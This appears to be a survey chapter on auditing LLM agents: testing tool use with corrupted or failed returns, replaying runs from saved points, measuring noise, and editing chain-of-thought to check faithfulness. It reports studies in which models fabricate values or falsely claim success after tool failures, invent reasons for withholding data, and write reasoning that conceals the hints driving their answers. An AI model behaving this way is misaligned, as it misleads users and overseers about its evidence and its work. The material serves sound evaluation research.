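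Yang and colleagues made something close to this comparison. When they replaced the right answer with a value from an unrelated question, so that the search results gave "11" as the German chancellor, average adoption fell from 68.0 to 12.6 per cent, which shows that the agents were not copying everything. An explicit warning had much less effect. Among six models told to take reliability labels into account, adoption was 70.3 per cent for results labelled "Low" and 74.9 per cent for those labelled "High".

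Instructions can make models adopt corrupted returns less often, but sometimes also lower accuracy with genuine ones. Telling the same six models to compare returns with what they already knew reduced adoption in web search from 75.4 to 67.6 per cent, but also lowered accuracy with genuine results from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent. Telling them to check conflicting returns with further tool calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0 per cent, but left accuracy with genuine results unchanged. A test that used only corrupted returns would have made the first instruction look better, because it would not have measured the drop in accuracy with genuine results.

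Returning nothing is also a useful test because it shows what the agent would do without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept an agent's instructions and tools the same and varied only what the tools returned. On questions that combine facts from several pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when it received genuine pages, 52.7 when it received no evidence and 2.8 when it received misleading pages. So the agent used the genuine pages, and it did far worse with misleading pages than with none. We can't tell from the score how many of the failures were false answers, because an agent that reported finding nothing relevant would also score about zero.

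### Copying another model's prediction

A tool can also be a second model whose predictions are often wrong. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to sort research papers into 40 subjects. The tool was a graph neural network, which predicted a paper's subject from its features and citation links. The agents could also request an anomaly score, and were told that a higher score meant the network was more likely to be wrong.

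An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 97.6 to 99.2 per cent of the time, depending on how similar a paper's neighbours were to it. The agent was clearly following the tool rather than reaching the same conclusions independently, because its answers with the tool matched its answers without any tool only 17 to 37 per cent of the time. In 83 per cent of cases the agent made exactly one call and never looked at the anomaly score.

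This is good evidence of use and some evidence of deference. Copying was not a bad policy, though, because the network was right about 30 to 71 per cent of the time, against 16 to 42 per cent for the agent alone. Wang and Vemuri argue that deference reduced accuracy substantially, because a perfect selector, choosing for each paper among the answers of three versions of the agent, would have been 12 to 22 points more accurate. That comparison overstates the loss, because one version used a tool for looking up the subjects of neighbouring papers, which the copying agent did not have, and no real agent knows in advance which answer is right. The selection rules they built from available information recovered at most about a third of the gap.

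Near-total copying may also be peculiar to Qwen models. Agents built on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with the same kind of network 53 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively. They were right on only 32 and 36 per cent of papers, compared with 49 per cent for the network, so disagreeing with a tool is not in itself a sign of good judgement.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

An auditor can also make the tool fail, so that any value in the answer must be unsupported. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 questions about records in 16 fictional company systems, such as the balance of a bank account, so the model had to call a tool rather than answer from memory. However often the model retried, the tool returned a result that was unusable in one of eight ways.

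They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as a privacy policy that did not exist. The main analysis covers 688 questions that the tool claimed to be able to answer. With a typical business prompt, 14.10 per cent of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

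| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3 |
| Corrupted text, such as "#Zx!!" | 23.3 |
| Out-of-date information or an unavailable value | 18.6 |
| A record without the necessary field | 14.0 |
| No data | 8.1 |
| A record that broke off before the value | 3.5 |
| An error message from the server | 0.0 |
| A message that the call had timed out | 0.0 |

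In the first six cases, the tool still returned a status of "ok". The model reported failures accurately when the tool flagged them, but not when it had to work out for itself that the data was useless.

Sethi and colleagues count two different behaviors as fabrication. A model that answers "The current balance is $4,182.30" has invented a figure, while one that answers "The current balance is #Zx!!" has copied the return too literally. The second answer depends completely on the evidence. The two highest fabrication rates are for returns that put something else in place of the value, which suggests that copying accounts for many of these cases. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model made up numbers.

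Definitions matter even more in Singh (2026), *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, a similar test of four older models. Singh classed 56.6 per cent of responses as fabrications. In one of these, the tool had returned a null value with a success code, and the model replied that no profile data was available for a certain user. Many people would call that a fair reading of the tool's output.

The zero rates for announced failures also depend on the user's request. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a clearly reported failure, such as a crashed test run, and had people label the responses. Without special instructions, 22.8 per cent of responses falsely claimed success, and these were concentrated in certain kinds of request. When the user demanded a choice between fixed options, the first three models tested falsely claimed success 85.0 per cent of the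 time, while the rate for neutral requests was close to zero. The tasks also differed between these requests, so the demand may not explain the whole difference.

Both groups found that a required format helped. Sethi and colleagues made the model write a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, and dishonest responses fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. Zhu and colleagues required separate entries for status, evidence, limitations and next action, and false claims of success fell to 0.8 per cent. These figures do not show how often the formats would make a model reject a good tool result, because every task involved a failure.

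### Computed, seen and used

All of these experiments gave the agent something false or useless. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) found where evidence was lost while leaving its content unchanged. Their agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. PHREEQC writes its results to a long report, and an agent can also have it write chosen values to a second file with more digits.

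The researchers changed only how the report reached the agent. In one condition, the tool returned the text of the report, shortened if it was very long. In another, it returned a table of contents, and the agent had to open the sections it wanted. PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and label each run on a numerical question without a human or model judge:

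- **Computed:** did any of the agent's simulations print the right value?
- **Seen:** if so, did that value appear in anything the agent received?
- **Used:** if so, did the agent choose the matching answer?

Each percentage below is a share of the runs that passed the previous step. The results are for GPT-5.2:

| How the report arrived | Computed (%) | Seen (%) | Used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the report | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
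| Table of contents | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| Table of contents, with an instruction to round correctly | 66.4 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Table of contents, with an instruction to answer from the report | 63.1 | 95.4 | 98.8 |

With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 computed the right value at least as often but lost it more often at the next two steps. GPT-5.2 and two other GPT models did not open the report in 42 to 60 per cent of runs, and usually read their own second file instead. In one run, GPT-5.1 found an acidity of 2.75065 in that second file and chose 2.750, although the report gave the correct value of 2.751. GPT-5.2 cut off the extra digits instead of rounding in 26 of the 35 cases where doing so led to a wrong option. Telling it which file to trust solved the problem, but instructions on how to round made no difference.

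The label "used" means that the agent saw the right value and then gave the matching answer, which could occasionally happen by luck with four options. It doesn't establish that the value caused the answer. The second file is also a redundant copy, so altering only the report would have left many of these answers unchanged even though they came from the simulation.

The agents in the two conditions also ran their own simulations, which could have caused some of the difference in accuracy. To rule this out, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued the same run once with the report's text and once with the table of contents. Accuracy was still 9.4 points lower with the table of contents.

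## Replaying an agent's run from a saved point

Replay means restarting an agent from a saved point in its trace, with one thing changed or nothing changed. In the example described at the end of the last section, researchers stopped GPT-5.2 partway through a task and continued the same run in two different ways. Replay is useful because comparing two complete runs rarely isolates the effect of one piece of evidence.

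Suppose the auditor changes the retailer's revenue in the filing from 48.2 to 51.7 billion and runs the agent again from the start. This time the agent happens to open a news article first, finds 48.2 billion there and never opens the filing, so its answer stays the same. If it does open the altered filing, what it reads there can affect every later step, including which documents it searches for.

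### Why identical runs differ

Agents also take different routes when nothing has changed. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, the same prompt often produces different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

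The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many other requests the server is handling, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Someone auditing a commercial model usually can't make this change.

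Small differences between runs grow as an agent works. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 tasks. Across ten passes with identical settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, and setting the temperature to 0 did not make the results steadier. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of their text. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

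### How replay works

To test whether the retailer's agent used the filing, the auditor would:

1. Record a complete run, including every tool return.
2. Restore the agent to the moment just before it received the filing.
3. Change the revenue in the filing to 51.7 billion and let the agent continue on its own, several times.
4. Restore the same moment, change nothing, and let the agent continue the same number of times.
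5. Compare the two sets of answers.

The fourth step is needed because the original run is only one sample of what the agent might have done from that point. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) therefore reruns the original action instead of relying on its recorded outcome. An agent that failed once might succeed half the time when restarted, so an auditor who compared a changed run only with the original failure could mistake a lucky success for an effect of the change.

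In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether models could repair an agent's failed run by replacing one of its actions. Before using a run, they replayed the agent's own action five times, and they call these unchanged continuations a "paired placebo". They kept a failed run only if at most one of the five continuations succeeded, and a successful run only if at least four did. Of 143 runs, 103 met this standard. Discarding the other 40 makes effects easier to detect but also removes the runs in which chance mattered most.

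Estimates from a few continuations are rough. Zhang measured the effect of changing an agent's action at 172 points, using two separate sets of continuations. Estimates from 16 continuations per action correlated at 0.74 with those from the second set, compared with only 0.24 for estimates from a single continuation.

Restoring the state can also go wrong. According to Shah (2026) in *Causal Agent Replay*, the model's own state consists of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history. The agent's environment is harder to save. *RippleCP* (2026), which studies saved points in coding agents' runs, stores the files and the transcript but not running processes or open tool sessions, so a program the agent had left running would be missing after a restart. Canale and Soulis check for such gaps by repeating every earlier action and confirming that each tool returns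 a result identical to the recorded one. Actions such as sending an email or making a payment cannot be undone, and Shah uses only simulated tools.

Replay keeps everything before the change the same, but everything after it still varies. Shah points out that resampling an unimportant early step also resamples the decisive step that follows, so the early step can seem to matter. Comparing with unchanged continuations from the same point largely solves this, because they resample the later steps too. *TRACER* (2026), a method for deciding how much of each tool's output an agent should keep, also gives the changed and unchanged continuations the same random seeds to cancel sampling noise. This helps less once their text differs, since the same random number may then select a different word.

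### Correcting unsupported claims

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) used replay to test what makes a model withdraw a claim it had no grounds for. Each task gave Qwen3-32B a table of five candidates, with one important entry missing, and asked whether exactly one candidate qualified. The instructions said that missing meant unknown, not false, and allowed the model one tool call to look up the entry.

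In one task, a candidate needed three entries marked "YES" to qualify. Lucas had all three. Emma had two, and her third was missing. The model reasoned that if Emma's missing entry were "YES", two people would qualify. It then decided not to count her because it could not confirm the entry, and answered that Lucas was established as the only candidate who qualified.

To detect such claims, a program filled in the missing entry with each possible value. If the correct answer depended on the value, any claim the model made without looking it up was unsupported, even if the claim was right. The model gave 512 responses to 256 prompts, each run with two random seeds. It called the tool in 469 of the responses and made an unsupported claim in 33, or 6.4 per cent.

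Bronder then restored the exact conversation for each of the 33 claims and continued it three times with the same random seed. Each continuation supplied a different tool return:

| What the tool returned | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the claim | Emma's entry is "YES", so Lucas is not the only one | Model withdrew 33 of 33 claims |
| No information | The tool reached Emma's entry but gave no value | Model kept 33 of 33 claims |
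| Evidence for the claim | Emma's entry is "NO", so Lucas is the only one | Model kept 33 of 33 claims |

The three tool returns had the same format and length and differed only in a one-character code for the value, so neither an extra turn nor the arrival of a tool return can explain why the model withdrew its claims. With 33 cases, the results are consistent with a true withdrawal rate as low as 91 per cent after contrary evidence and as high as 9 per cent after no information.

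The supporting evidence is a useful control because it shows that the model did not back down whenever it received a value. But it does not prove that the model used the supporting value, since the model also kept every claim when it received no value.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the same code always stood for the contrary evidence, so the model could have succeeded by withdrawing its claim whenever it saw that character. In the final version, Bronder rotated the meanings of A, B and C between prompts and gave the model a key. The model withdrew 14 of 14 claims when A stood for the contrary evidence, 10 of 10 when B did and 9 of 9 when C did. These results rule out a fixed response to one letter. However, the model only had to look up a letter in a key it had already seen, which is much easier than interpreting a filing.

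Replay was especially useful here because the unsupported claims did not appear consistently. Of the 31 prompts that produced them, 29 did so with only one of their two seeds. If Bronder had restarted those conversations with new seeds, many of the claims might not have reappeared.

A second model, Gemma 4 31B, called the tool in all 512 responses and made no unsupported claims, so its correction rate is undefined. Gemma may have called the tool because an entry it needed was missing, or it may call an available tool regardless. Bronder did not test it on tables with no missing entries, which would distinguish these explanations. Gemma also ran with the sampling settings recommended for Qwen instead of those Google recommends for Gemma, which could have affected how often it called the tool.

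The experiment used two closely related kinds of artificial table and tested only whether a model withdraws a claim, not whether it adopts one after first declining to answer. The rate of unsupported claims is also a poor guide to other settings. In an earlier experiment by Bronder, the same Qwen model made them in 21 of 64 cases, about five times as often. Eleven of the 21 were right by luck, and when a program fetched the missing entry for all 21, the model kept those eleven and corrected the other ten.

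### The same verdict from different evidence

Bronder's tasks had a single piece of missing evidence and a fixed answer format. A research agent chooses which documents to read, so its evidence can change while its answer stays the same. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such cases while studying faulty computer chips that silently produce wrong numbers.

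Their agents searched a collection of scientific abstracts, read some of them and decided whether they supported a claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information to judge it. The researchers saved the relevance scores that the search tool had computed on healthy and faulty chips. They then ran the agents on healthy chips with each set of scores, so that only the search results differed.

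One claim was that reactive oxygen species, which are chemically reactive molecules, activate the protein FoxO3a when neurons die. With the healthy scores, Gemma 3 4B cited a sentence about these molecules and autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their parts. With the faulty scores, it read a different abstract and cited a sentence about how the molecules help cells sense the size of microbes. Both times it correctly answered that the claim was supported, but neither cited sentence supports it.

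An auditor who compared only the verdicts would have concluded that the faulty scores made no difference. The unchanged verdict also suggests that the agent's answer did not depend on which of the two abstracts it read. The agent may have relied on prior knowledge or on the wording of the claim, but the audit cannot show which.

Yi and colleagues repeated the comparison eight times for 27 combinations of a claim and a set of faulty scores. Gemma read and cited different evidence every time in four combinations, and Qwen3.5-4B changed its citations every time in three. No verdict changed in any completed comparison, and restoring the healthy scores always restored the original evidence. But with an earlier version of the prompt, the faulty scores had changed nine verdicts, so these agents' verdicts are not always stable.

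The seven repeatable cases involve only two claims, and the researchers chose the 27 combinations because the faulty scores changed the top ten search results. They also ran 382 comparisons without selecting for such changes. In these, the citations from a healthy run differed from those of a run with faulty scores five times, and from those of a second healthy run eight times. Without the second healthy run, the five differences would have looked like an effect of the faulty chips.

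Another of their experiments shows why the saved point has to come before the agent reads the evidence. An agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol used predictions from a separate program to choose which of 2,009 compounds to test for a heart-safety risk. Faulty predictions changed its decisions in 39 of 102 requests. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it corrected none of the 39, but restoring the agent to its state before reading the file and then giving it correct predictions corrected all of them. An auditor who alters the retailer's filing after the agent has opened it may also see no change, because the agent still has the old figure in its message history.

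### Subtracting run-to-run noise

To separate the effect of the faulty scores from ordinary variation, Yi and colleagues compare pairs of runs and count how often they disagree. With *H* for the healthy condition and *C* for the changed one, they calculate

δ = CH − (HH + CC)/2.

CH is the rate of disagreement between a changed run and a healthy run. HH is the rate between two healthy runs, and CC is the rate between two changed runs.

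Suppose an auditor replays the retailer's agent on questions about many companies, with original and altered filings. On average, answers disagree in 30 per cent of pairs across the two conditions, 10 per cent of pairs with the original filings and 14 per cent of pairs with the altered ones. Then

δ = 30 − (10 + 14)/2 = 18 percentage points.

The formula includes CC because a change can make an agent more erratic without consistently moving it to a new answer. For one claim, Qwen read the same documents in every run with the healthy scores and in all but one of its eight runs with the faulty scores. CH was therefore 12.5 per cent and HH was 0. The unusual run differed from the other seven faulty-score runs, so 7 of the 28 pairs disagreed and CC was 25 per cent. This gives δ = 12.5 − (0 + 25)/2 = 0. Subtracting only HH would have left an apparent effect of 12.5 points from a single unusual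 run.

The averages for the selected combinations were:

| Model and measure | CH (%) | HH (%) | CC (%) | δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, documents read | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, sentences cited | 12.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Gemma, documents read | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemma, sentences cited | 21.9 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 20.2 |

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same correction in *ReplayLens* to test how agents learn from records of past results. They ran GPT-6 Astra twice in each condition. Swapping the scores attached to past actions changed the model's decisions, but moving each action together with its score to another place in the record did not. The correction is particularly useful for a hosted model like this one because an auditor can measure its random variation but can't switch it off.

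For a single question, δ has a simple interpretation. Let *p*ₐ be the probability of answer *a* in the healthy condition and *q*ₐ its probability in the changed one. Two independent healthy runs agree with probability Σ*p*ₐ², and a healthy and a changed run agree with probability Σ*p*ₐ*q*ₐ. Substituting these into the formula gives

δ = ½ Σ(*p*ₐ − *q*ₐ)².

The true value is therefore zero when the two conditions produce the same mix of answers and positive otherwise, although an estimate from a few runs can be negative. Because δ is based on squared differences, it makes partial shifts look small. Suppose the agent always answers "48.2 billion" with the original filing, but with the altered one gives that answer 80 per cent of the time and "51.7 billion" the rest. The rate of the original answer drops by 20 points but δ is only 4, so auditors should report the answer rates as well.

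### Deciding whether two answers are the same

All these disagreement rates depend on what counts as a different answer. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are different strings, but Queens is part of New York City, so both can be correct. There are four common ways to compare free-text answers:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Match exact values | Treats "48.2 billion" and "48,200 million" as different |
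| Extract claims and compare them | Drops a qualification, such as "before restatement" |
| Measure similarity with embeddings | Treats "48.2 billion" and "51.7 billion" as the same |
| Ask another model | Makes mistakes that are hard to predict |

Exact matching works well when an answer is a number in a known unit, but much less well for names and descriptions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which a model might write as "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". Counting shared words only partly solves this. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) treats "the early Polish state" and "Poland" as the same answer, but they share no words.

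An auditor can avoid much of this by extracting the claims that matter, or by making the agent fill in fixed fields. Yi and colleagues used fixed fields, which let them compare verdicts, documents and cited sentences separately. But strict formats can leave runs unfinished. With their first prompt, Gemma failed to finish 586 of 1,386 attempts, mostly after the system rejected badly formatted actions. If one condition causes more formatting errors than the other, the completed runs may no longer be comparable.

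An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so a program can score how similar two texts are, usually with 1 as the maximum. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check based on such scores in a working system. The check was supposed to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, but it flagged none of 56. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, far above the system's cutoff of 0.60. The scores were especially misleading when a quantity had changed, which is the kind of edit an auditor makes to a filing.

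These test sets were small, and some other embedding models did much better at separating reversals from paraphrases with the same amount of shared wording. But the best cutoff varied with how much wording the two texts shared, so no single cutoff worked well. Low scores are also ambiguous because, as *Robusto-2* (2026) points out, two answers can score low when they contradict each other or when they address different questions. To address this, it has a model judge first whether the answers are comparable and then whether they agree.

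Model judges are usually the best option for free text. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on short factual answers. Model judges were among the most accurate, and exact matching was among the least. A word-overlap measure could be good or mediocre depending on its cutoff. The judges checked answers against reference answers, which is slightly different from comparing two runs. Ilia and Aziz also reviewed 61 papers that used automatic judges, and only 14 had checked them against human judgments.

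How much a judge's errors affect δ depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose it wrongly separates 5 per cent of matching pairs and wrongly merges 10 per cent of differing pairs, regardless of condition. In the example above, CH, HH and CC become 30.5, 13.5 and 16.9 per cent, so δ falls from 18 to 15.3 points. The false differences cancel out, but the missed ones reduce δ. If the judge misses changed figures in particular, as the similarity check did, δ could fall close to zero even when the agent follows the altered filing every time.

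## Editing the written reasoning to see whether the answer follows

An agent's written reasoning can also look like the basis of its answer. If the retailer's agent writes "Sales rose 4 per cent from 46.3 billion, so they were 48.2 billion" and then answers "48.2 billion", a reader will assume the answer came from the calculation. Researchers call such step-by-step text a chain of thought, and many rely on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the subject. The model classified 21.7 per cent as building methods or safety arguments that hold only if the text reflects how a model reached its answer.

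An auditor can test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning by editing part of that reasoning, rerunning the model from that point, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the standard versions of this test. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. It wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question, which they changed in four ways:

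- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had another model reword the beginning, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.
- They replaced all of the reasoning with dots, in case the model benefited only from the extra processing that comes with a longer text.

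In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly answered 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its written reasoning, the model followed the edit and calculated 6 per cent. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent instead of 7.2.

The researchers summarized the first two tests with a score that is roughly the average share of answers that changed, taken over all the points where they cut or edited the text. Four of the eight sets show the range:

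| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers without improving accuracy, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses its reasoning. The scores for mistakes may be slightly too low, because only about 80 per cent of the edits clearly introduced a plausible mistake.

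Rewording made little difference to accuracy, and dots did not improve it. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models solved more problems with the help of meaningless filler, particularly after training designed for it. This model's result with dots therefore does not hold for language models in general.

When an answer stays the same after part of the written reasoning is cut, Lanham and colleagues treat this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning written after the conclusion was settled. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. A model that did use its written steps can also give the same answer if the remaining steps repeat what was cut.

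### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A hint test changes the question instead of the reasoning. The tester adds a hint pointing to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In an early version of this test from 2023, Turpin and colleagues always put the correct option in the same position in a prompt. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in the prompt about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

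This is still better than older models managed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention such clues significantly more often than ordinary ones. In that study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training, 7 per cent. The two figures for R1 differ by 20 points, so the rate depends heavily on the set-up.

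Hint tests measure whether the reasoning leaves out something important, but they don't measure whether the model used the reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Thought Branches* that a model can use reasoning that omits the hint. They collected 40 traces in which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut each trace after every sentence, pasted the text before each cut into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually from early in the trace, so the effect didn't come only from the last sentences, which push a model towards the conclusion in any trace. The hint had biased many small steps that together led to the answer.

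Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that traces classed as unfaithful by a hint test are often incomplete instead. The test classed at least 80 per cent of the traces from three small models as unfaithful. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in over 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one, so the models did use some of this reasoning. But a trace that omits the decisive influence still gives its reader a false account of where the answer came from.

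They also found that, almost 90 per cent of the time, one model mentioned the professor's hint in at least one of 16 attempts. A model that mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of independent attempts would reach about the same rate, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, and someone who read only one of its traces would usually find no mention of the hint.

### Edits that imply one new answer

When someone edits free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what the new answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate step into the answer. In one, a model fills in a checklist about a student's chemistry answer, and the grade is the number of items marked "True". Qwen-3 8B marked seven items "True" and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to "False", it gave a 6, as the rule requires.

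They tested twelve models with up to 235 billion parameters. Let *m* be the model's own intermediate step, *C*(*m*) the answer that it implies and *y* the answer that the model gives. An asterisk marks the same things after the edit. They compared two rates:

consistent before = share of cases where *y* = *C*(*m*)

consistent before and after = share of cases where *y* = *C*(*m*) and *y*\* = *C*(*m*\*)

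The gap between the two is the share of cases where the answer matched the model's own step but did not follow the edited one. Averaged over the twelve models, the gaps were:

| Task | Intermediate step | Edit | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | Checklist | Flip items | 18 |
| Check a claim against evidence | Answers to yes-or-no questions | Flip answers | 24 |
| Check a statement against a table | Query that tests the statement | Change a column or operator | 7 |
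| Predict a program's output | Value of each variable, line by line | Change a value | 24 |

The small gap for tables is not reassuring, because only 29 per cent of answers matched the model's own query to begin with, which left little room for a drop.

The program task is harder to interpret than the grading task. One example program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. The researchers changed the 4 to a 7, which implies an output of 14. But the prompt still contained the program, which returns 8. A model that answers "8" may have ignored the written steps, or it may have detected that one was wrong. Its output doesn't show which, because the prompt required it to write only the final value.

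Larger Qwen models did especially badly on this test. The 235-billion-parameter version was consistent before the edit in 74 per cent of cases, but consistent both before and after it in only 16 per cent. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the answer directly from the program. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the models were correcting errors without saying so.

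In a further experiment, the researchers told models that someone might have edited the intermediate step and that it took priority over everything else, which removes the reason to correct it. For Qwen-3 8B, the share of cases in which the answer was consistent with the step both before and after the edit rose from 52 to 63 per cent on grading, stayed at 30 per cent on programs and fell from 31 to 21 per cent on claims. Reluctance to accept a false step therefore does not fully explain the inconsistency, unless this small model failed to follow the instruction.

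The researchers also had models pass the intermediate step to a tool that worked out the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, and they conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation. However, the model now only had to copy the edited text into a tool call, which it could do without relying on that text to reach its own answer. The tool is therefore a good way to make a system follow its checklist, but it is less useful for finding out why the system didn't follow it before.

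The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one. If error correction explained most of the unchanged answers, we would expect the opposite. But the repairs were all on questions where the model had made the error itself, and these are probably harder.

### Requiring the reasoning to hold together

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, let the model keep writing after the edit, so that it could object. They collected 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and programming. For each one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of twelve open models' reasoning and counted a case only if the argument conflicted with the model's original position.

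A model counts as faithful on a problem if its output passes two tests. Its position must stay consistent from the reasoning to the answer, both with and without the flawed argument, unless it explicitly identifies the flaw that made it change course. The argument must also have had an influence, meaning that the position of either the later reasoning or the answer differs from the original run. Suppose a model originally chose B and the inserted argument supports C. If the original run was consistent, the formula gives these results:

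| What the model does next | Consistent | Influenced | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for C and answers C | yes | yes | yes |
| Points out the flaw, argues for B and answers B | yes | no | no |
| Argues for B without mentioning the flaw and answers B | no | no | no |
| Argues for C, then answers B without explanation | no | yes | no |

In the second row, a model that finds the flaw and openly returns to its original answer has done what most users would want, but the combined score counts this as a failure because the final answer did not change. The headline figure of 49.7 per cent unfaithful cases therefore includes some sound corrections. They are probably a minority, since most failures came from inconsistency after the researchers inserted the argument.

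The consistency test is the more useful part for an auditor because it distinguishes open corrections from silent ones. Models were faithful in only 24 per cent of programming cases and 28 per cent of mathematics cases, compared with 70 per cent of law cases. Han and colleagues think silent corrections are more common in mathematics because a model has to fix an error to reach the right answer, while a legal argument can reach its conclusion in several defensible ways.

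Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples reduced the faithful share from 60 to 46 per cent in one family of models and from 61 to 51 per cent in another. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards the right answer in the right format, so it doesn't penalise a model for contradicting its own reasoning.

### An agent that accepted a false premise

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied a similar test to an agent built on GPT-4o. He reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step, let it rewrite the remaining steps, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the similarity *S* of the old and new answers from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 − *S*. He counted a violation when the answers were very similar even though the edit strongly contradicted the original step. The violation rates were 92 per cent for general knowledge, 96 per cent for science and 20 per cent for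 mathematics.

These rates are rough. The paper mentions 500 questions in one place and 30 audited traces in another, and 30 traces are too few to produce all three percentages. The similarity scores also need to be compared with scores from reruns without edits.

In one case, Khanzadeh took a question about global warming and replaced the agent's first reasoning step with a denial that humans are changing the climate. The agent's final answer was nearly the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97. He concludes that the agent used its reasoning only to justify an answer it already had.

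The result does not establish that the agent ignored the reasoning, because it may have read the false premise, recognized that it was false and rejected it. A climate scientist who found that premise in her own notes would also reach her usual conclusion. Khanzadeh observes that agents often identify the contradiction in a later step and return to their original view. He regards this as a failure of faithfulness, but if the later steps corrected the earlier one, the answer may have depended on the reasoning.

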